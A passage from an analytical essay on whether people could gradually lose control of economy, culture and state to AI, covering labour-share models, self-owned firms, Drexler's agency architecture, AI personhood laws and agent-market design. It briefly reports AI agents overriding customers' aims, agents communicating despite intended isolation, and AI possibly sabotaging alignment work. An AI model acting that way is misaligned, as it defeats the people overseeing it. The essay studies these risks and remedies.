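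In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson used economic research on delegation to criticise Christiano's prediction that people would gradually lose control to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Hanson expects the losses from imperfect agents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI lets us do twice as much, we might lose twice as much to imperfect agents, but we would still be better off. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide what they do or coordinate with each other, but not that it is harder simply because they are clever. Many of their models already assume perfectly rational agents.

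Hanson asks us to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to manage the kingdom. The child would not obviously be better off with stupid ones. Hanson thinks that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should explain why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the literature and consulted economists to see whether existing research supports this criticism. Christiano told them that his prediction didn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, build up influence and use it to do harm later. Similarly, if an employee uses her wages to buy a gun and shoots her employer, calculations of agency rents don't include the loss.

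Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, which is the situation that worries people about AI. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but many AI risks involve actions that nobody thought of. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its conclusions completely.

Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions or rivals preventing abuse, since human agents also betray people when they can get away with it. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would stop using AI if they couldn't enforce agreements with it. That seems likely at first, but less so once a company depends on AI for most of its work.

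Hanson replied in the comments that people could make the same complaint about any theory, and that economists could build models with the missing features. His reply is fair, and Carlier and Davidson agree that new models could help estimate how large AI systems' rents would be. Difficult tasks would tend to increase the rents, while competition between AI systems that are easy to copy would reduce them.

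Some researchers have started to apply these ideas to real systems. A comment on Hanson's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on the early models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their customers' aims in a simple shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the same economics applies when one AI agent delegates to another, because each may have information the other lacks. An owner who puts an AI manager in charge of other AI systems may therefore have several principal-agent problems at once.

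If Hanson is right, though, people are more likely to hand over their decisions. A young ruler who benefits from a cleverer adviser has good reason to leave more decisions to that adviser, and so do rival rulers. Carlier and Davidson suggest in a footnote that under strong competition, perhaps in a war, delegating to a risky AI system could be worthwhile for whoever does it, even though it leaves humanity worse off on average. The bicycle manufacturer faced the same problem, because most of the damage from a disaster would have fallen on other people. Drexler expects leaders to weigh the risks of giving up control, but a leader who counts only her own share of those risks may give up too much control.

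### Can people keep up?

Leaders could also keep their formal authority while giving up much of their actual control. Drexler suggests approving strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for AI to contracts between people, which usually leave some possibilities out. A contract to buy peas, for instance, might not specify what happens if the peas are rotten. People can often turn to a court or to shared customs to fill gaps in a contract, but the AI system itself may have to fill gaps in an approved strategy, and there will be many more of them in times of rapid change.

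Commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Peter McCluskey took Drexler's prediction to mean that senior people would have AI services capable of strategic planning and would probably restrict everyone else's access to them. McCluskey thought this depended on fairly responsible organisations developing such services well before anyone else, which he considered plausible but one of the weakest parts of the report. Even if they did, most people might lose influence over decisions that affect them while their leaders kept control.

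In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised a different worry, that AI could change the world faster than human judgement can adapt. Just as a system trained in familiar conditions may fail in unfamiliar ones, human judgement may fail when new technologies and social situations arrive too quickly. Dai objected to the view that the main danger is what people choose to do with AI, because AI can also make people worse at choosing.

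Shah was more hopeful, and suggested building services to predict how disruptive a new technology would be or to point out people's blind spots. Dai doubted that a narrow AI system could learn to do this, because there are few past examples and the next technology may be quite unlike them. A system with broad enough understanding might manage it, but by then AI would probably have created many of the technologies that people needed warning about. Today's language models have broader knowledge than the narrow services Dai had in mind, so they can at least suggest consequences that a leader might have missed. It is much harder to know whether to trust those suggestions when nobody has seen a similar situation.

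## Would owning and spending keep people in control once their work is not needed?

A warehouse worker makes none of her company's strategic decisions, but she still has some influence over it. The company has to pay her enough to stay, and if she and her colleagues go on strike, it can't deliver anything. Most people have this kind of influence over the organisations around them. They would lose it if AI did their jobs, even if directors and presidents still made the big decisions.

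Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people to function. They call this implicit influence, as distinct from explicit control such as voting or choosing what to buy. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them and never hold an election.

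| | Explicit control | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Customers choose what to buy and shareholders vote | Companies need workers, and customers who earn wages |
| Culture | People choose what to read, watch and believe | Ideas spread only if people create them and pass them on |
| State | Citizens vote and take the government to court | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

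AI that can do people's work removes much of the dependence in the last column, which also weakens explicit control. People without wages have less to spend. They can still vote, but a government that doesn't need their work or their taxes loses less by ignoring them. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks their refusal, and automated weapons would remove that risk.

The effect on culture is less obvious. A movement that persuaded its members to stop farming would soon starve, so ideas like that have rarely lasted. If machines did the farming, the movement could survive and grow. Culture could also change before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people who work alone will first compete against teams of humans and AI. Those teams could drive them out by working faster, even if what they produce reflects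 human values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in the three areas would reinforce one another. Suppose AI does most of the work in a country. The companies that own it then pay most of the taxes and fund most political campaigns and advertising. They promote the view that faster automation is progress, voters come to accept it, and the legislature repeals a rule protecting some of the remaining jobs. Protecting people in one area can also put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less.

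The same connections could also work in people's favour. If people still have most of the money, they can pay for books and films they like and for politicians who protect them. Much therefore depends on whether people would lose their economic power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it, and that depending on AI need not put them in that position. People depend completely on electricity companies, for example, but can still regulate them.

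### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens' work. A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources such as oil, which a fairly small workforce can extract and foreigners will buy. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial preview of what might happen when a government can fund itself from the output of machines.

*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. But it overstates the case by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say over who governs, which is much closer to relative disempowerment.

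Norway has also earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives make a large difference. But Norway's experience is only limited reassurance, because even an oil-rich government needs people as teachers, police officers and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not.

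### How labour's share could fall toward zero

Labour's share is the percentage of the value of output that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines and software. How labour's share changes as machines multiply depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and companies respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

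In a standard model, if capital per worker becomes k times as large, then:

labour's share = 1 / (1 + R × k^((σ − 1)/σ))

R is capital's starting share divided by labour's starting share. If capital starts with 40 per cent and labour with 60, R is about 0.67.

| Capital per worker | Labour's share if σ = 0.5 | Labour's share if σ = 1 | Labour's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
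| 100 times as much | 99.3% | 60% | 13% |
| 10,000 times as much | 99.99% | 60% | 1.5% |

When σ is below 1, extra machines make workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel's example, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. When σ is above 1, machines stay useful even as they multiply. With σ at 2 and 100 times as much capital, output is about 21 times as large and wages are 4.6 times as high, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 13 per cent.

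Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, responded to Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war intervenes. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. They expect this to change once robots and computers can do everything workers do, because a new machine will no longer need a person to run it. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent.

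Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, which is the work without which growth would slow. People may keep some of the other work, but their pay settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to reproduce everything people do, and the economy has another 100 units doing similar work. People then earn half of all income. If the economy's computing power grows to 9,900 units, total output rises from 200 to 10,000 and people's share falls to 1 per cent, although each person earns the same as before. An account of the model in Fortune (2026) describes wages as becoming "decoupled from GDP". The hosts of the economics podcast Empiricrafting discussed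 the model and thought labour's share would probably stay above zero for centuries, because people prefer other people to do some kinds of work. One host gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI, while the other had no firm view.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a labour share of zero is a very special case. It could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people, so that nobody had an advantage at any task. Otherwise capital would have to keep growing without limit, which requires each additional machine to earn enough to attract investors, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could stop that growth.

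Rapid progress itself could do the same. Suppose an investor could earn 5 per cent elsewhere and is considering buying a robot that costs $100,000. If the robot loses 10 per cent of its value each year, it has to earn about $15,000 a year to be worth buying. If better robots appear so quickly that it loses half its value, it has to earn about $55,000. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes each machine riskier to own. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, and then stop.

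This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that. If workers received 30 per cent of income instead of 60, companies and governments would have much less reason to consider their interests.

### What labour's share has done so far

Labour's share in the United States was about 65 per cent in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) and 63.9 per cent at the beginning of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

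These figures fit the models, but they are weak evidence that AI is responsible. GDN Online notes that labour's share has been falling for decades, and lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. Companies also still need workers. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent and hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. At the average pace since 2000, labour's share would take about another 130 years to reach zero. The models predict a much faster fall, which would be a break from the trend.

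### Who would own the machines?

Labour's share could fall to almost nothing without reducing the share of income that goes to people, as long as people owned the machines. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) keeps the two questions apart with an index that adds up everything AI systems earn, both from their work and from capital they own, and divides it by total income:

S = (AI wages + income from AI-owned capital) / total income

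Let S be the share of income that goes to AI systems. People receive the rest, 1 − S, whatever happens to wages. If workers earn 5 per cent of income and human shareholders receive the other 95 per cent, S is 0. If AI systems own capital that brings in 60 per cent of income, S is 0.6.

For S to rise, some companies or AI systems would have to keep what they earn. Suppose that people own 99 per cent of all capital, and firms that own themselves have the other 1 per cent. Such a firm has no human shareholders, and nobody receives its profits. Everyone earns the same return, but people spend 4 per cent of their capital a year while the self-owned firms reinvest everything. After t years:

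human share = 99e^(−0.04t) / (99e^(−0.04t) + 1)

| Years | Share of capital that people own |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 20% |
| 200 | 3% |

The return doesn't appear in the formula because both sides earn it, but it does affect how much people's wealth grows. If the return is 6 per cent, their capital grows by 2 per cent a year after spending, so by year 200 they are about 55 times richer than at the start but own almost none of the economy.

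Starting with fewer self-owned firms only delays this. If those firms begin with 0.01 per cent of capital instead of 1 per cent, people's share falls below half after about 230 years instead of 115. But if no firm can own itself, people still own all the capital after 200 years. If people spent more, the economy would grow more slowly, but they would still own every firm.

### Could AI systems become owners?

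The AI researcher Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that independent AI systems would accumulate wealth even if people owned everything at first. To prevent this, owners would have to capture all the value those systems created. They would need to know exactly what each new business was worth to the AI running it, which is very hard in a fast-changing economy.

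Beren argues that even small losses to newcomers would add up. If newcomers get 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, and each round is so large that older wealth hardly counts, the original owners' share of all wealth falls to half after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks that existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half in each round, the original owners would hold less than 1 per cent of all wealth after seven rounds.

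The calculation explains why old fortunes lose their importance, but in the past the new fortunes that overtook them belonged to other people. For AI systems to own the new fortunes, somebody has to let them keep the money they make. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the review of research on principals and agents, says he can't see why competition would push anyone to do that. A person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds.

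Davidson adds that AI systems might save very little even if they earned wages. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $1 an hour to run and charges $5. Other people would start more copies until the price fell close to $1, leaving the lawyer with almost nothing to invest. This seems right for work that any copy can do. But a firm with a large network of customers or a secret technology can stay profitable for much longer, and so could an AI system that ran such a firm.

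Davidson has the better argument on this question, at least while AI systems cannot legally own property. Beren also sees little direct economic reason to build fully independent AI, and expects it to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy.

### Would human owners stay in charge?

People can own an economy without controlling it, but so far this has not been much of a problem for shareholders. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader says he knows very little about what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. Companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests, and people are happy to buy the shares.

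That is a serious objection, because owners can benefit from a business without following it closely. But passive shareholders rely on other people to monitor the company, including auditors, judges, journalists and large investors. If AI did those jobs too, an ordinary shareholder would rely on AI to find out whether AI was cheating him. Beren points out that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and expects the gap to be much wider when the managers are faster and more intelligent than any investor.

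Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. That is true today, but most people do not rely on property alone. A worker who loses her savings to fraud can go on earning, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends could lose everything at once.

Beren compares people in an automated economy to the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. These landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from railways and factories. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, often peacefully. The new wealth came from new kinds of capital, which they didn't understand and mostly didn't buy.

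A modern landowner could avoid this mistake by buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large public company. But the fastest growth may be in companies that index funds can't buy. Trammell and Patel report that private firms now hold 19 per cent of corporate capital in the United States, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and that much of the new wealth from AI arises in private firms open mainly to large investors.

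Davidson expects people to use AI to invest for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return and each person's share of the world's wealth would stay fixed. But in the example of the self-owned firms, people earned the same return as the firms and still lost nearly everything because they spent more.

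The same arithmetic applies among people. Trammell and Patel conclude that if nothing intervenes, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and take well-judged risks. Foundations that commit to spending slowly would do especially well. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mixture of investments, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The result could be even more unequal, because shares are less evenly owned than wealth in general, and 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022.

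Ownership therefore protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects most people. The 42 per cent would lose their wages and have no dividends to replace them.

### Can rich customers keep the economy human?

The remaining owners would still have enormous sums to spend, and companies would compete to give them what they wanted. An economy that built yachts and private space stations for a thousand families would be very unequal, but it would still serve people. A closed loop of self-sufficient firms couldn't take over as long as those families owned the firms and wanted something from them. Davidson thinks customers would keep control of culture in the same way. AI might write nearly every song and film, but people would decide which ones to pay for.

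However, culture also shapes what people want. An AI system with no money could still influence a billionaire by writing what he reads every morning. Davidson replies that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, while those who choose more carefully will flourish and others will copy them. This copying should protect people from harm that shows quickly, such as an addiction that makes someone lose his job. It is less likely to protect them from a belief that makes its followers richer for fifty years and then leaves their grandchildren powerless.

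### Could governments redistribute the gains?

If a few people owned nearly everything, governments could tax them. Davidson says governments could also take more than half of anything AI systems earned and give that money to people. In the example above, a yearly tax of 4 per cent on the capital of self-owned firms would keep people's share at 99 per cent, even if people spent all the revenue.

Very little generosity might be enough to end material poverty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving 1 per cent of it to people abroad would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling every six months, this would take eight years. The calculation is a strong answer to the fear that people would starve, but someone who lives on a billionaire's gift has no more influence over the economy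 than before.

Trammell and Patel see reasons why redistribution would become easier. Governments would no longer have to worry about high taxes discouraging work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But investors could also shift their capital away from high taxes more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. He keeps his existing factories there but builds all new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the second country has twice as much of his capital as the first after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. An effective tax would therefore need most countries to cooperate, and a country that refused might soon be richer than all the others combined.

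Timing is another problem. Albrecht points out that while companies still need workers, taxing capital lowers wages because each worker has fewer machines to work with, which counts against taxing heavily now. *Position* argues for acting early, because governments may not want to redistribute once they stop needing their citizens. Both could be right, in which case the best time for the tax economically would come after the best time politically.

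Whether governments would still listen to voters is the hardest part to predict. Trammell and Patel suggest that people have power if they are needed for production or can cause destruction, and AI may increase the second kind of power by making it easier for individuals to cause enormous damage. A government might have to keep such people reasonably happy. This is an uncomfortable foundation for democracy, and possibly an unreliable one, since Trammell and Patel also accept that a robotic army would make revolts easier to suppress.

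People can also keep formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax authority still works in the king's name, but the king can't decide how the government spends the money. An elected parliament might similarly sign whatever its AI systems prepare. The comparison is weaker as a guide to how control would be lost, because English kings lost most of their power through a civil war, an overthrow and the fear of further revolts, which nobody could have missed.

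### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson's main criticism is that gradual disempowerment is convincing only when it turns into one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AI systems don't really do what people want, or a small group ends up with all the power. He accepts that most people could lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he doubts that the last few dozen, who run the leading governments and AI companies, would lose theirs as well. They could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of the familiar dangers.

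In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks people would lose control by default even if developers learn to align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power.

Part of the disagreement is about whom the AI would be loyal to. Suppose a finance ministry uses AI to write its budgets. If the AI is loyal to the ministry as an institution, it may protect the ministry's interests against the minister, leaving her little choice but to sign. If it is loyal to the minister personally, she can do without the officials who might have refused an improper order. If it is loyal to the public, somebody has to decide what the public wants. A developer could reasonably call the AI aligned in each case, but the first could leave nobody in charge and the second could give one person far too much power.

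Leaders might also give up control knowingly. A president or an owner could accept an arrangement that made him rich and powerful for the rest of his life and left everything to AI afterwards. Rivals who cared about the longer term might have to accept similar deals to avoid falling behind. Davidson would say that a leader could instead hand control to an AI that represented human interests. He also warns against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better.

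Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several competing countries, whose systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People come to think it fair that AI systems spend some resources on their own aims, and those who object use less AI and fall behind. The scenario only works if AI is moderately misaligned. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

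*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost influence. AI companies need customers, investors, electricity and permission to build. People who had lost their jobs could withhold some of these or vote for parties that would. This is a good reason to expect resistance early on, while people still have votes and money, but a weaker one later, when companies might get most of what they need from one another.

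Davidson thinks people can leave much of the work on this problem until it begins to appear, since they will understand it better by then and will have AI to help. Falling wages would be hard to miss, but people might not notice that they were losing ownership. In the example of the self-owned firms, with a return of 6 per cent, people are nearly three times richer after 50 years and still own 93 per cent of all capital. They could easily reverse the trend at that point, but they would have little sense that anything was wrong.

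## What could keep an automated economy under human control?

Drexler's main proposal for keeping people in control applies to individual projects. People can follow a project from start to finish, whereas a loss of ownership that takes a century is hard to notice. Under the proposal, very capable AI systems could plan and carry out large pieces of work, but no single system would both decide what to do and do it.

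### Organising one large project

In 2023, Drexler called this arrangement an "open agency", using "agency" to mean an organisation. He now also calls it "agency architecture". Several AI systems propose plans, others look for faults in them, and people choose one. Further systems carry out the plan in steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems check the results, and people revise the plan or drop it.

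Suppose a coastal city has $2 billion to spend on flood protection. Officials ask planning models from four developers for plans that fit the budget and keep the harbour open, and the models return 40. Rival models criticise the plans. One finds that a cheap sea wall would stand on sinking ground, and another finds that a drainage scheme would flood a neighbouring village. The council compares the best remaining plans and chooses a movable barrier. One system designs the gates, another orders steel within a $300 million limit, and a third schedules the dredging. After the first winter, a monitoring system that took no part in the construction reports that silt is building up twice as fast as expected. The council changes the gates and cancels the last stage.

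| | One agent told to protect the city | An agency architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent holds it for years and may resist changes | Officials supply it as a request and can change it |
| Plan | May stay hidden inside the agent | Written down so that others can criticise it and carry it out |
| Action | Whatever helps the agent reach its goal | Limited jobs for separate systems |
| Correction | People may have to overcome a system that resists them | People revise the plan at set points |

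Drexler expects planners in this arrangement to accept correction because a planning model produces many proposals and people throw most of them away. He also wants the evaluators to reject badly explained plans, a point that *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* develops for language models. He thinks a single agent is fine for a quick, narrow job such as driving a car.

The architecture specifies roles but does not require a different system for each. A company could fill every role with copies of one powerful model, which would be convenient but would remove much of the protection against collusion.

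In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to the human institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, even though no single person understood everything involved. The comparison works well for a flood barrier, which, like a Moon mission, has an identifiable customer and a definite end, but it is less helpful for an economy, which has neither.

The city ordered its barrier because residents feared floods, but the companies in Critch's production web could organise all their projects the same way and still work only for one another. Drexler's architecture helps people get what they ask for from AI, but something else has to ensure that the requests keep coming from people.

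Human attention could also run short. Suppose a ministry's staff can properly compare the plans for 50 large projects a year, and AI makes it possible to start 500. The ministry can leave 450 projects waiting or give each of the 500 a tenth of the attention. Drexler's architecture is safer if the ministry leaves projects waiting, but the ministry may be competing with a rival that doesn't wait.

### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

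Kulveit and colleagues consider the economy, culture and the state together. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they offer four groups of partial remedies: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human influence, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests.

Some of the measurements already exist, such as labour's share of income, which the United States publishes every quarter. Kulveit and colleagues also want a figure for AI's share, separate from labour and capital. National accounts don't provide one, because what an AI system earns normally counts as its owner's income. Other proposed measures include how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised. The closest evidence comes from studies of individual companies,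 such as METR's study of AI research at Anthropic.

Regular statistics would help people notice losses that are otherwise too slow to see. In the earlier example of firms that own themselves, their share of capital doubled from 1 to 2 per cent in less than 18 years, and annual figures would have shown the increase.

Decisions are harder to count than capital. If AI negotiates a merger and the chief executive signs the papers after five minutes, a survey might record the decision as human. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

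To limit that influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue they generate. Some of the tax could pay to keep people in important work. California's legislature passed an oversight bill in 2026, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate its output. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. It would protect workers from some unexamined mistakes, but a supervisor who has to confirm fifty dismissals in an afternoon may not examine them closely.

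Kulveit and colleagues expect limits like these to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

Their proposals for strengthening human influence include faster democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and better forecasting. For example, people could bet on what unemployment will be in five years if parliament taxes AI, and separately on what it will be if parliament doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts would give voters some idea of the tax's effect. AI delegates could also represent people who can't follow every decision. But in Anthropic's office marketplace, people hardly noticed when a weaker model got them worse deals, so they might not notice a poor delegate.

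More direct control by voters would not necessarily solve the problem, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes that AI might be causing, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Their last proposal is a field of research that hardly exists yet, which they call "ecosystem alignment". It would study how to preserve human values in a society of many interacting people, institutions and AI systems.

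### Can a company exist without a responsible person?

Restricting what AI may own would prevent self-owned firms from accumulating capital, but American company law may already allow such firms. People with claims against a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business, can normally take the company's assets but not those of its owners, who are called members.

Oxford Law Blogs (2019) published an argument that software could run an LLC with no members. An LLC's operating agreement can make rights and duties depend on a program's output. Members can usually amend the agreement, which keeps people in charge. But in many states, a company with one member can apparently continue after that member leaves, with no member left to amend the agreement. Such a company could keep its profits indefinitely, like the self-owned firms in the earlier example. This is one reading of the statutes,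 and a court or legislature could reject it.

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered, is considering a supervised test of AI-managed companies. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that could own property, make contracts and go to court. It would need one owner, a person or another entity, who provides enough capital. The owner would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to provide that capital, or after using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

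The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the company could do anything an ordinary company can, although the proposal excludes banking.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would drive these businesses offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. The concern is reasonable, but both have a stake in the project, Patibanda-Sanchez as Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay as the head of Norm Ai, the company leading the work. The owner can be another entity, so a chain of companies could separate the AI from any person unless the final law prevents it.

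The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it. Quinn also noted that the bill would exempt many records from the state's freedom of information law, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from the test.

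Capital requirements may protect the public less than they appear to. In an analysis presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI companies cost almost nothing to create. A company with $10 million could pay in full for a $5 million accident. If its owner instead divided the money among 100 companies, each would have only $100,000, and the same accident would leave victims with $4.9 million in unpaid losses, even if each company met its own capital requirement.

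Insurance could cover the gap if accidents were independent, but Zucca also points out that many of these companies would run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $1 million of damage. An insurer would normally expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If a shared defect causes all the accidents, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then face $1 billion in claims at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but Zucca finds that under current rules it would pay only a small part of the cost.

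Other states have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies hold rights and make contracts. Idaho was the first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the bill's sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota and Utah followed. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as a fourth, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the state's bill as pending in June.

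Denying personhood to an AI system does not necessarily stop it from running a company, because the company is already a legal person and the AI only has to make its decisions. Bills in Ohio and Missouri are meant to close this gap by barring AI from serving as an officer, director or manager. A planned Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

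*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that AI personhood would be disastrous and recommends, among other things, control by natural persons. Applied to companies, such rules would give courts someone to hold responsible. They would be less effective at ensuring that humans make the decisions, since a human director can sign whatever the software recommends. A company can also usually register in one American state and do business in the others, so a strict law in Ohio might lead AI-run companies to register in Delaware instead.

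### Rules for markets of AI agents

Responsible owners would not prevent every failure, because agents that each follow their owners' instructions can still cause a crash together. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes designing the markets in which agents trade. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "permeability" for how easily events in such a market can affect the human economy. They expect a highly permeable market to develop unless people plan something else.

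One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents trade computing time in credits, and the operator lets them convert at most $10,000 worth of credits into dollars an hour. If a fault sends the price of credits up a thousandfold, the agents can take out only about $830 in the five minutes before someone stops the exchange. But a limit on money would not contain every kind of damage. If the agents were allocating water to farms, a fault could still leave crops dry. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless.

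They also want each agent to have a lasting digital identity and credentials that others can check. A seller's agent might carry a signed certificate of its completed deals, and a regulator could revoke the certificate if the agent committed fraud. Governments might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Large bids could require extra approval, which would limit how much an agent could spend by mistake.

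People could not watch every transaction, so AI overseers would do most of the monitoring. If agents made 10 million trades a day and the overseers flagged one in a thousand, a second automated layer could freeze those 10,000 trades, settle 99 per cent of them and send the remaining 100 to people. This would use scarce human attention well, but people would never see a fraud that the first layer missed. The July 2026 agents also found a way to communicate when OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so a market's designers should expect agents to look for gaps in its rules.

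When a group of agents causes harm, it may be impossible to tell which one was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the whole group as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. This would spare victims from tracing the fault through thousands of messages, but the group would need assets to pay them, so Zucca's problem would arise again.

Markets could also give people more equal influence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits to bid on shared resources such as computing power. Checking that each account belongs to a different human would stop people from using bots to claim extra credits. People with better agents might still bid more skilfully, and those without agents would need another way to take part.

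The researchers recommend small trials first, such as managing a university's electricity. A trial could show whether the rules work but could not make a whole economy adopt them. Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy becomes.

### The planned Manchester Compact

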